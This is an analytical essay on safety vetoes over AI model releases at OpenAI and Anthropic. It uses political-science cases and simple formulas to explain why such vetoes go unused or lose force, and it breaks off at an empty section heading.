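# Why safety vetoes over AI releases go unused, and how they lose force

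## What a deployment veto is and who holds one at AI developers

A deployment veto is a formal power to stop or delay the release of a product on safety grounds. Spaceflight, aviation and banking have versions of it, and some developers of advanced AI models now do too. The best-known example in AI belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small group of directors at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Outsiders know little about its use. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever had to halt a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

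The person or committee with the veto is its holder, and each use of the veto is a refusal, whether or not it stands. After a refusal, the release can go ahead only if the holder relents or someone higher up overrides the decision. People often mistake advice for a veto, but executives can ignore advice without breaking any rule, even if it comes from an expert whose advice they nearly always follow.

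A sign-off is a rule that nothing is released until a named person approves it. If that person doesn't act because they are ill, undecided or afraid of an argument, the release is blocked, whereas under a plain veto it would go ahead. A regulator's licence works like a sign-off, except that the approver is outside the firm and has legal authority. For example, an American airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can carry passengers, and no executive at the manufacturer can overrule the agency. A firm creates its own deployment veto, so someone inside the firm can usually change it.

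A company can also decide not to release a model without anyone using a veto. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). If the chief executive made that choice, it was ordinary management. It was a veto only if a veto holder stopped people who would otherwise have released the model.

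### The six parts of a veto

Any veto has six parts, which are easier to tell apart with an example. In this hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model called Heron on a Friday in June.

The *holder* of the veto on Heron is a committee of three directors. The holder's *information* is what the holder learns, from whom and how early. The committee receives Heron's test results on Wednesday evening, in a summary that the product team wrote. The *trigger* is the written condition under which the holder may or must refuse. Here, the committee may refuse if Heron gives a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. A trigger can be much wider, such as "any safety concern", or so narrow that it covers almost no real case.

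The *default* is what happens if the holder says nothing. If the committee has not replied by noon on Friday, Heron is released. If no reply meant no release, the veto would instead be a sign-off. An *override* is a decision by someone higher up to release despite a refusal. For example, the chief executive could release Heron over the committee's refusal after putting her reasons in writing. The last part is *who can remove the holder*, which is easy to overlook because it seldom appears in the same document as the others. Even without an override, the chief executive could get her way with the next model if she can replace two of the three committee members over the summer.

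OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fill in these parts very differently.

### OpenAI: from the advisory group to the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development.

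This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Two weeks later, it was still judging its Astra model by the existing thresholds (*Path to Astra*, 2026), so the 2025 text is the best guide to the current rules.

Suppose OpenAI wants to sell a new frontier model. Staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different functions. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for a deeper investigation first, such as a laboratory study or attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur,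 the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release. These three options do not include recommending that OpenAI never release the model, and OpenAI wants the group's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

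The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. That person makes the final decision on release and may accept any remaining risk. He or she can also decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The SAG therefore only advises, though one provision may give its advice more weight. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, so an executive who went against the group could not count on keeping it quiet inside the company.

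The SSC sits above the CEO, but its role in the 2025 framework is modest. It has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from management, but only the full board can reverse a decision. OpenAI also wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public mission alongside its duties to shareholders, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan. In California, the review led to a firmer text six months after the framework, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025.

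Clause 11 is the key provision. Under it, the SSC keeps its authority to order the company to reduce a risk, and its orders can go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee may use this authority even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Because of that last phrase, the SSC can stop a release without showing that anyone broke the Preparedness Framework. It can do so even if the model stayed under every threshold, the SAG recommended release and the CEO agreed. The committee keeps this power under clause 11 even if OpenAI relaxes the framework's requirements, which makes the power more important. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces it publicly and stays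 more protective than that developer.

Kolter has described the power more mildly, telling O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A committee that can only request delays has less power than one that can require them, but one verb in an interview is weak evidence of which kind this is.

It is harder to tell what happens if the committee does nothing. Clause 9 provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Taken literally, this means the company can't release a model until the committee approves it. Clause 11 reads like a plain veto, under which a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. Clause 9 also ties the approval right to practice before the restructuring, which looks more like a veto. OpenAI's *An update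 on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes company leaders briefing the SSC on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, having the power to delay a release until its concerns are met. The contract presumably settles the question. OpenAI has to give it to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

On paper, the SSC has fairly good access to information. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its directors, plus any other safety and security material they get. Under the framework, the committee can also demand reports, and OpenAI promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. But much of what reaches the committee will have passed through management first, and the right to demand reports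 helps only if members know what to ask for. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff.

Nothing in the memorandum lets the company's executives or board override the SSC. The committee belongs to the foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The SSC is more vulnerable to the foundation's own board, which granted its authority by a resolution in September 2024 and can presumably revoke it. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before any material change to that authority, but does not need the attorney general's consent. The attorney general also has no say over individual models, so the arrangement is much weaker than a licensing requirement.

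The memorandum also contains no rule on how a member of the SSC can lose their seat. It bars the chair from the company's board but not the other members, and a director who sits on both boards has reason to care about both. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two foundation directors, including the SSC chair, had to be people who do not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The company's certificate of incorporation also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security, and not the financial interests of stockholders. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards that requirement as the most important of the twenty concessions that the two attorneys general obtained. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit tax law, is less sure that a rule can have so much effect.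 With so many directors on both boards, she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

On 28 May, OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach. The newer framework sets a lower bar for harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It does not give anyone new the power to block a release, and refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that leaves release decisions to the CEO. In Europe the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has a duty of oversight, and the SSC sees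 material changes to the framework.

### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An appendix adds conditional commitments, under which Anthropic aims to follow the recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers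 are doing so too.

For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its present protections or better ones. Its recommendations to the industry are more demanding and call for a strong argument that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The company also publishes Risk Reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. A would-be veto holder could justify blocking a release much more easily by citing a fixed threshold than by disputing this overall judgement.

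Since version 3.1, Anthropic's policy has also stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). This freedom is not a veto, because it belongs to the same company that wants to release the model.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the body that might check the company. It is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Version 3.2 of the policy entitled the trust to regular briefings, allowed the trustees to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and gave them approval over the company's choice of reviewers. These powers are useful, but they all concern information. The trust's other main power is to appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's account of the prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters,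 which gives them control over the other three seats. They also helped select the first trustees, but the trust chooses its own new members. Anthropic announced the most recent, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke.

None of this gives the trustees a direct say over a particular model. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new majority would then have to instruct the chief executive, which could take longer than the release itself. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the prospectus about who normally decides on releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to leave such questions to the board.

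Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have also published safety frameworks, and the same six questions apply to them. The answers for OpenAI and Anthropic follow.

| Part of the veto | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The SSC, a committee of the foundation's board. The SAG only advises, and the CEO or a delegate decides. | Unclear from the prospectus. The trust has no stated veto over a particular release. |
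| Information | The chair sees what the company's directors see and may attend their meetings. The committee can demand reports. | The trust gets regular briefings and can ask for outside review of Risk Reports. |
| Trigger | Any safety or security ground, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. | No fixed trigger for a veto. The company weighs risks against benefits and may pause whenever it sees fit. |
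| Default | Unclear. An "approval right" suggests that silence blocks; a power to halt suggests that it does not. The memorandum does not require publication of the contract. | Unclear, since the holder is. |
| Override | None for the company. The foundation's board could presumably change the committee's authority, with notice to California's attorney general. | Unclear, since the holder is. |
| Who can remove the holder | No rule in the memorandum for members of the SSC. The CEO or a delegate appoints the SAG. | The trust can remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes control the other three seats. |

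## Judging a veto that has never been used

If Zico Kolter had told the Associated Press that his committee at OpenAI had never halted a release, outsiders would still not know whether it had real power to do so, because two opposite explanations would fit his answer.

A veto that has never been used can be live or dead. It is *live* if the holder would refuse a release that deserved it and the refusal would stand. Otherwise it is *dead*. A live veto can go unused through deterrence, when staff know what the committee would refuse and so test for longer, add safeguards or drop the plan before the model reaches the committee. A dead veto can go unused because staff propose whatever they like, nobody expects a refusal, and the committee lets every release through.

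### Why a working veto may go unused

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described deterrence in the 1930s and called it "the rule of anticipated reactions". He argued that influence is hard to see because people who expect an objection change course before anyone objects. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, who was asked in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change its policy. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence, because officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and avoided policies they would later have to reverse.

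However, Friedrich inferred influence from silence only where somebody had forced at least one reversal, as the public did over Venezuela. A veto with no refusals doesn't meet that condition.

The same puzzle came up over American regulatory agencies in the early 1980s. Critics pointed out that Congress seldom held hearings on the agencies or investigated them, and concluded that they were out of control. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, replied that the evidence fitted complete control just as well. If Congress keeps a "club behind the door" and the agencies know it, Congress will rarely have to use it.

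The best-studied veto is the American president's. If he vetoes a bill, the old law stays in force unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him. If Congress knew exactly what he would accept, it would have little reason to send him anything else unless it had the votes to override him. Cameron explains in *The Presidential Veto* that vetoes therefore happen mainly when Congress misjudges the president or when both sides gamble on an override vote. Congress also sometimes wants a veto to make the president look stubborn just before an election. Without these complications, a veto that everybody understood would never be used.

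Presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, about 2% of those Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills when the president's opponents controlled Congress. Threats were much more common than vetoes. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* found a veto threat in 24% of the formal policy statements it examined from the Bush administration and 48% of those from the Obama administration.

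Both threats and vetoes change bills. Cameron compared the texts of bills before and after a threat, and found that Congress commonly compromised. He also used roll-call votes to estimate where vetoed bills and their re-passed versions lay between left and right, and found that the new versions had often moved towards the president. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of anonymous student notes on his book *Veto Bargaining*, puts the share of re-passed bills with some concession at 80%, but the notes come with no guarantee of accuracy.

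Researchers can also look for deterrence without counting vetoes or threats, as Kiewiet and McCubbins did in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose an agency spent $100 million last year. Congress wants to give it $140 million this year, and the president would prefer $110 million. If they fail to agree, a stopgap law keeps spending at $100 million. The president prefers that to $140 million, so he would veto the bill Congress wants. But he is no worse off with $120 million than with $100 million, since each is $10 million from his preferred figure. If Congress lacks the votes to override him, it passes $120 million and he signs, so the unused veto has reduced the budget by $20 million from what Congress wanted.

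Now suppose the president wants $160 million. If he vetoed a bill for $140 million, the agency would get $100 million, which he likes even less. Congress can therefore ignore a veto threat, and it passes $140 million. His veto can lower spending towards the stopgap level but can't raise it.

Kiewiet and McCubbins therefore expected the president's budget requests to matter much more when he wanted to spend less than Congress did. Data on 43 federal programmes and agencies after the Second World War strongly supported this. If presidents had got their way only because they were popular or persuasive, we would have less reason to expect such a lopsided pattern. A deployment veto should be lopsided too, because its holder can use it to get a later or more cautious release, but not a bigger budget for safety research, unless the firm wants something from the holder in return.

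This may not fully carry over to a committee that has never refused anything. Cameron points out that every American president has had the veto, so nobody can compare Congress's behaviour with and without it. A bigger problem is that members of Congress have watched presidents veto hundreds of bills and have good reason to take the next threat seriously, while staff at an AI developer may never have seen a refusal. Staff might still expect one because of the veto holder's reputation or a clear written rule for when to refuse, but that would need separate evidence.

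A count of refusals can also make a veto look stronger than it is. Grover Cleveland vetoed 304 bills in his first term, and most of them would only have given benefits to individual veterans who did not qualify. Similarly, a safety committee that has blocked a dozen minor features might still be unable to stop a flagship model.

### How powers lapse through disuse

Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill in 1708, and no British monarch has done so since. Parliament never abolished the power, but a convention stands in the way of using it. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Conventions in Court* (2013), defines a convention as "an unwritten but obligatory constitutional custom or norm". One leading example is that the monarch acts only on the advice of ministers. According to Vermeule, the settled view in Britain and the Commonwealth is that courts may recognise conventions but should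 not enforce them. The main obstacle to a royal refusal today is therefore political. Several other European monarchs also have a veto in principle but not in practice, according to *Veto Power*, a survey of formal models of vetoes.

Canada's case is more recent and better documented. Its constitution of 1867 lets the federal government annul any provincial law within a year of receiving a copy, a power known as disallowance. The government annulled 65 laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943, according to Dalwood (2024), *Original Powers*. These figures add up to 112, though Dalwood also cites a total of 121. The last law it annulled was an Alberta law against leasing land to "any enemy alien or Hutterite". Most scholars of the Canadian constitution now regard the power as obsolete.

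Since the federal government last used its veto in 1943, the provinces have kept passing laws that it strongly objects to, so deterrence does not explain why the veto has gone unused. Federal governments have challenged provincial laws in court, or asked the courts to review them, instead of annulling them, as one would expect if the veto had lost its force.

The constitutional scholar Richard Albert, in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, calls this kind of lapse "constitutional desuetude". Politicians stop treating a written rule as binding after they have knowingly left it unused for a long time and publicly rejected it. Albert considers all of these conditions necessary, so a power that nobody has had occasion to use hasn't lapsed, however old it is.

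Albert's account, as Dalwood presents it, also explains how disuse can make a power unusable even though it remains in law. After decades without a refusal, people stop expecting one. A provincial government drafts its laws with the courts in mind and gives no thought to disallowance. The expectation then becomes a convention, so that a refusal looks like a breach of the rules even though the rules allow it, and the political damage from using the power becomes intolerable. A federal government that annulled a law today would have to defend the existence of the power as well as its opinion of the law. The first to use the power again would suffer most of that damage, which is one reason a holder might prefer to wait for a clearer case.

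These three reasons a veto loses force can reinforce one another, but they call for different remedies. If staff have merely stopped expecting refusals, one well-founded refusal may be enough to change their minds. If they think a refusal would be illegitimate, the same refusal could start a fight that the veto holder loses.

The loss of the Canadian power may not matter much, because the courts took over its work. Peter Hogg, a leading authority on the constitution, argued that judicial review and democratic responsibility had left no room for it. An AI developer's veto could lapse just as harmlessly if, say, a government regulator began to license releases, but its disuse is more worrying if nothing has replaced it.

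Albert's theory fits AI developers imperfectly because their vetoes are new. OpenAI's committee has had its authority for about two years, which is very little time for a convention to form, and nobody at OpenAI has publicly repudiated the power. If the committee's veto has no force now, it more likely never had any than lost it through disuse.

### Whether practice can repeal a written power

Dalwood argues that disuse can never end a written power, because people can always appeal to the text against current practice. On this view, officials do not own the powers of their office, so a prime minister who neglects a power has no right to give it up on behalf of every successor.

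Dalwood also disputes that Canadian politicians ever repudiated disallowance. In 1971 the federal government offered to abolish it as part of a package of constitutional changes, but Quebec rejected the package. Ten years later the provinces insisted on a "notwithstanding clause", which lets a legislature override certain rights, and the federal government withdrew its offer. Both sides knew they could repeal the power and left it in place. Canada's Supreme Court had already ruled in 1938 that the power was still in force and limited only by the procedures in the constitution.

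The 1938 ruling is weak evidence, since governments were still using the power at the time. The negotiations are better evidence, because they show that politicians thought disallowance was worth bargaining over. But the politicians did not then use it, and being willing to keep a power in the text is different from being willing to face the consequences of using it. Dalwood may well be right that a disallowance would be legally valid, but someone judging a deployment veto needs to know whether the holder would refuse next week's release and whether the refusal would stand.

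The objection matters more for revival. *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause* (Albert, 2018) described that clause as another lapsed power and discussed how to revive it. In 2023 Saskatchewan invoked the clause for a law on pupils' names and pronouns. Anyone willing to accept the consequences can still use a power that remains in the text, so a dormant veto is worth more than no veto.

A veto can also lose force because decisions stop reaching its holder. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but presidents have increasingly made other kinds of international agreement that don't need this approval. Bill Clinton submitted about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about twelve and Barack Obama about five, while Donald Trump submitted five in his whole first term, according to figures that Gerhardt (2025) quotes in *Historical Gloss and the Erosion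 of Constitutional Safeguards*. The Senate could reject every treaty it received and still have little control over foreign agreements. If only new models need review, a developer could similarly bypass a safety committee by calling a new model an "update". Judging a committee that has refused nothing therefore requires knowing how many of the firm's releases it saw.

### What silence is worth in numbers

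A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a record with no refusals should change an observer's mind. Before looking at the record, the observer thinks a firm's veto is equally likely to be live or dead. The holder would refuse 5% of launches if the veto were live and none if it were dead.

The firm then makes 20 launches without a refusal. If the veto is live, each launch has a 95% chance of getting through, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 0.36. If the veto is dead, all 20 are certain to get through. Because the observer started with even odds, the probability that the veto is live falls from 50% to 0.36 divided by 1.36, or about 26%. The observer should be more doubtful than before, but the 20 launches don't prove that the veto is dead.

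Suppose instead that the firm has made three launches it later called mistakes, and the holder refused none of them. A live veto would have stopped each with probability 0.6. The chance that it would miss all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, so the probability that the veto is live falls from 50% to about 6%. The 20 launches in the earlier record lowered it much less, and it would take 54 ordinary launches without a refusal to lower it as far.

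| Record without a refusal (invented numbers) | Chance of this record if the veto is live | Probability that the veto is live, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 launches, 5% refusal rate | 0.36 | 26% |
| 20 launches, 1% refusal rate because of strong deterrence | 0.82 | 45% |
| 1 mistaken launch, 0.6 chance of a refusal | 0.40 | 29% |
| 3 mistaken launches, 0.6 chance of a refusal each | 0.064 | 6% |
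| 3 mistaken launches, 0.1 chance of a refusal each | 0.73 | 42% |

A lack of refusals is weak evidence that a veto has lost its force, because deterrence can also explain it. If staff can predict what the holder would refuse, they might bring so few bad proposals that the refusal rate is 1% instead of 5%. Twenty launches without a refusal would then lower the probability that the veto is live only to 45%. If deterrence were perfect, a clean record would be no evidence at all. But deterrence can't explain a bad launch that went ahead, because a live veto should have either discouraged the team from proposing it or led the holder to refuse it. When time is short, the launches that went wrong are therefore the most useful part of a firm's record to examine.

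The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.6, which is easy to set too high with hindsight. A launch can be a mistake for reasons that nobody could have known at the time. The figure should be the chance that a competent holder with a live veto would have refused on the evidence available before the launch. If the danger was nearly invisible and that chance was only 0.1, three mistaken launches lower the probability that the veto is live only to 42%. If management kept warning signs from the holder, the lack of a refusal is little evidence of whether the holder had the courage to refuse, but it does show that the veto would not have protected anyone.

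The multiplication also treats the three launches as independent. If all three went wrong because of the same flaw in the same test, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the answer moves back towards 29%. The sample is biased too, because firms choose which launches to call mistakes. An outsider would do better to use incident reports, recalls and withdrawn features than the firm's own admissions.

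### Traces of deterrence

If a veto is deterring people, they are changing their plans, and changes of plan usually leave a record inside a firm. Four kinds are worth looking for:

- Withdrawn proposals. A team drops a release, or part of one, before the holder rules on it. The best evidence is a message from the time that gives an expected refusal as the reason.
- Moved dates. A launch slips after the holder asks a question or demands another test. The delay means more if the team spends the extra time on safety work.
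- Conditions attached. The product goes out to fewer users or with stronger safeguards than the team first proposed. Successive drafts of the launch plan will show what changed, much as successive versions of a bill show what a president gained.
- Disputes taken upward. A product team asks the chief executive or the board to overrule the holder. People don't usually go to that trouble over an objection that they could ignore.

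None of these signs is conclusive. Teams also delay launches because of bugs, shortages of computing power or fear of lawsuits, and careful engineers would add safeguards even if nobody held a veto. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence of the committee's power only if somebody expected it to refuse. Good advice can produce similar changes, and some bankers think a risk officer's influence matters more than a veto. The outcomes of disputes taken to a higher level also matter, because a team that appeals often and always wins is bypassing the veto holder.

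It therefore helps to look at what happens when the veto's holder changes. Weingast and Moran did this for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, and the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured senators' views using a liberal campaign group's ratings, which predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on the commission's affairs. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. The commission's choices followed the subcommittee's views even though formal sanctions were rare.

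After the 1976 election, almost the whole subcommittee changed. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 out of 100 between 1977 and 1979, while the commission was still pursuing many cases that the old members had favoured. Hearings and sanctions followed. This fits Cameron's view that vetoes come from misjudgement, because the commission had adapted to one set of overseers and suddenly faced another.

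The correlation may instead exist because the commission and the senators agreed. Michael Pertschuk, the commission's chairman from 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee to which the subcommittee belonged. Still, an assessor can look for the same pattern at an AI developer. When a strict chair replaces a lenient one, a veto that still has force should produce a few refusals, or at least some hurried changes to launch plans, until staff learn the new standard. If the plans go ahead exactly as before, staff probably weren't taking the chair's views into account.

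## Finding out why the holder stays silent

A veto holder who thinks a launch is dangerous may still let it through because she fears for her job, or because she is so sure the chief executive will overrule her that she sees no point in objecting. Another may be willing to block the launch but never hear about the danger. In all three cases, outsiders see an unused veto, but protecting the holder's job would help only in the first.

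### The choice as a formula

A simple formula separates these reasons. The holder refuses a launch if

*qpv* + *pa* > *k*

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the launch will cause serious harm, *v* is the value she puts on preventing that harm, and *q* is the chance that her refusal stands. The blame she avoids by having objected is *a*, and *k* is what she personally loses by refusing, which might be a bonus, a promotion or the chief executive's goodwill.

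The formula compares her expected losses from silence and from refusal. If she says nothing, she runs a risk *p* of both the harm and the blame, so her expected loss is *p*(*v* + *a*). If she refuses, she loses *k* for certain. The harm can then happen only if somebody overrides her, and nobody can blame her for it, so her expected loss is *k* + (1 − *q*)*pv*. She loses less by refusing when *qpv* + *pa* exceeds *k*. The blame term doesn't contain *q* because her objection protects her reputation even if the launch goes ahead.

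Suppose a launch has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and, in arbitrary units, preventing the harm is worth 100 to the holder, avoiding the blame is worth 20, and the personal downside of refusing is 4. If she thinks a refusal has an 80% chance of standing, its expected benefit is 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 20, or 5, which is more than 4, so she refuses. If she thinks the chance is 50%, the expected benefit falls to 3.5, and she stays silent. The danger and the written rules are the same in both cases, but in the second she expects less support.

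Rearranging the formula gives the risk above which she refuses, *k*/(*qv* + *a*).

| Chance that a refusal stands (*q*) | Left-hand side for a 5% risk | Her choice when *k* = 4 | Risk above which she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.00 | Refuses | 4.0% |
| 0.65 | 4.25 | Refuses | 4.7% |
| 0.55 | 3.75 | Stays silent | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | Stays silent | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | Stays silent | 10% |
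| 0 | 1.00 | Stays silent | 20% |

Even a holder who is certain to lose will object to a launch with a risk above 20%, but only to put her objection on record, which protects her and nobody else.

The formula leaves out some things a conscientious holder would consider. Stopping a safe launch deprives customers of a useful product, and a refusal today may change the odds for the next one.

### How silence could weaken the next refusal

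Now suppose that *q* starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 after each launch without a refusal. The first five launches are safe, with a 1% risk each. The left-hand side is only 1 for the first and lower for the rest, so the holder is right to approve all five. The sixth launch carries a 5% risk, which she would have refused at the start, but *q* has now fallen to 0.55, so the left-hand side is 3.75 and she approves it. If the risky launch had come fourth, when *q* was 0.65, she would still have stopped it.

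This is erosion: a justified refusal becomes less likely to happen and to stand, while the written power stays the same.

People who think deterrence explains a lack of refusals reject the assumption that *q* falls. In their view, *q* is still 0.8 at the sixth launch, and the holder refuses it.

The example also fits the assumption poorly. A holder with a live veto would have approved the five safe launches too, so an executive who knew how safe they were would learn nothing about her from the approvals. *q* would fall only if executives couldn't tell safe launches from risky ones or were going by habit. The histories of NASA and Boeing are better evidence than arithmetic of whether this happens.

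### What the holder knows

If the product team knows that a launch has a 5% risk but the holder believes it is 1%, she will approve it even at *q* = 0.8, and job security would make little difference to her decision.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. It distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens). Someone with the right to reverse every decision may have little real authority if others have the information.

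In the model, a superior has the right to decide and a subordinate looks for projects. The superior can stand for a veto holder and the subordinate for a product team. At first neither knows which of several possible projects are good. By making an effort, the superior learns everything about them with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns everything with probability *e*. The superior's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth *b* to him. Two fractions, α and β, measure how far their interests agree. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets α*B* on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets β*b*.

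If the superior has learned about the projects, she picks her favourite. Otherwise she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because she expects it to be worth α*B* and the alternative is worth nothing. Each person's payoff is also net of the cost of their effort, *g*ₚ for the superior and *g*ₐ for the subordinate.

| Who has formal authority | Superior's payoff | Subordinate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
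| The superior | *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*ₚ(*E*) | *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*) |
| The subordinate | *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* − *g*ₚ(*E*) | *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*ₐ(*e*) |

An example with invented values shows how much information matters. Suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9, and the superior has formal authority. If she learns about 80% of projects, the subordinate gets his own choice only when she hasn't learned and he has, which is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18% of the time. If she learns about only 20% of projects, he gets his own choice 72% of the time, even though she still has formal authority. Her payoff before the cost of effort drops from 90.8 to 63.2.

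A heavy workload can cause such a drop. A superior with many teams learns less about each one and endorses projects she would otherwise have rejected. In the model, the firm always does best with some overload, because subordinates who expect little interference put more work into their proposals. That may suit a company that wants ideas from its divisions, but an overloaded safety committee would approve launches without enough scrutiny.

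Urgency has a similar effect. A superior can hold up a project while she investigates, but she loses profit while it is delayed. The sooner a rival product will make the project obsolete, the less time she spends investigating before she gives in. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners of a thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only after it is finished. The committee in the Heron example, with less than two days to study the test results, would be in the same position. A subordinate has a reason to submit a project late if his superior would dislike it, so lateness can be a reason to examine a project more closely.

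Adding members to a committee doesn't always improve oversight. If several people share the gains from catching a bad project, each has less reason to investigate and may leave the work to the others. In the model, adding overseers can reduce oversight, but it increases oversight if investigating gets very steeply harder the more of it each person does.

A veto can also reduce what people tell its holder. Suppose the subordinate already knows something that would make the superior's investigation easier. He gets β*b* if she learns enough to choose for herself and expects *eb* if she doesn't, so he shares what he knows only if β is greater than *e*. For example, if a product team's favourite plan is worth 10 to it, with β at 0.3 and *e* at 0.9, the team gets 3 when the holder is well informed and expects 9 when she isn't, so it keeps quiet. A team that nobody could overrule would lose nothing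 by telling her, so an adviser may hear more than a veto holder does when the two sides want very different things.

A veto does have this cost, but Aghion and Tirole's model may exaggerate it. The model covers projects that nobody understands at the outset, where more interference from a superior makes the subordinate work less. They contrast this with embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether an AI model has crossed a written danger threshold is more like looking for embezzlement, while judging an unfamiliar risk is closer to the projects they model.

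The model also assumes that an uninformed superior would rather accept a project than have none, which is often untrue of someone guarding against disasters. In one variation, the superior knows that one of the projects would lose her money but doesn't know which one. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate proves that his proposal is not the bad one. So a holder who knows little still has some power if she can check the proof, which means she needs something like test results that her own staff can rerun, rather than a product manager's assurance that the safeguards work.

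### Why an executive would let a refusal stand

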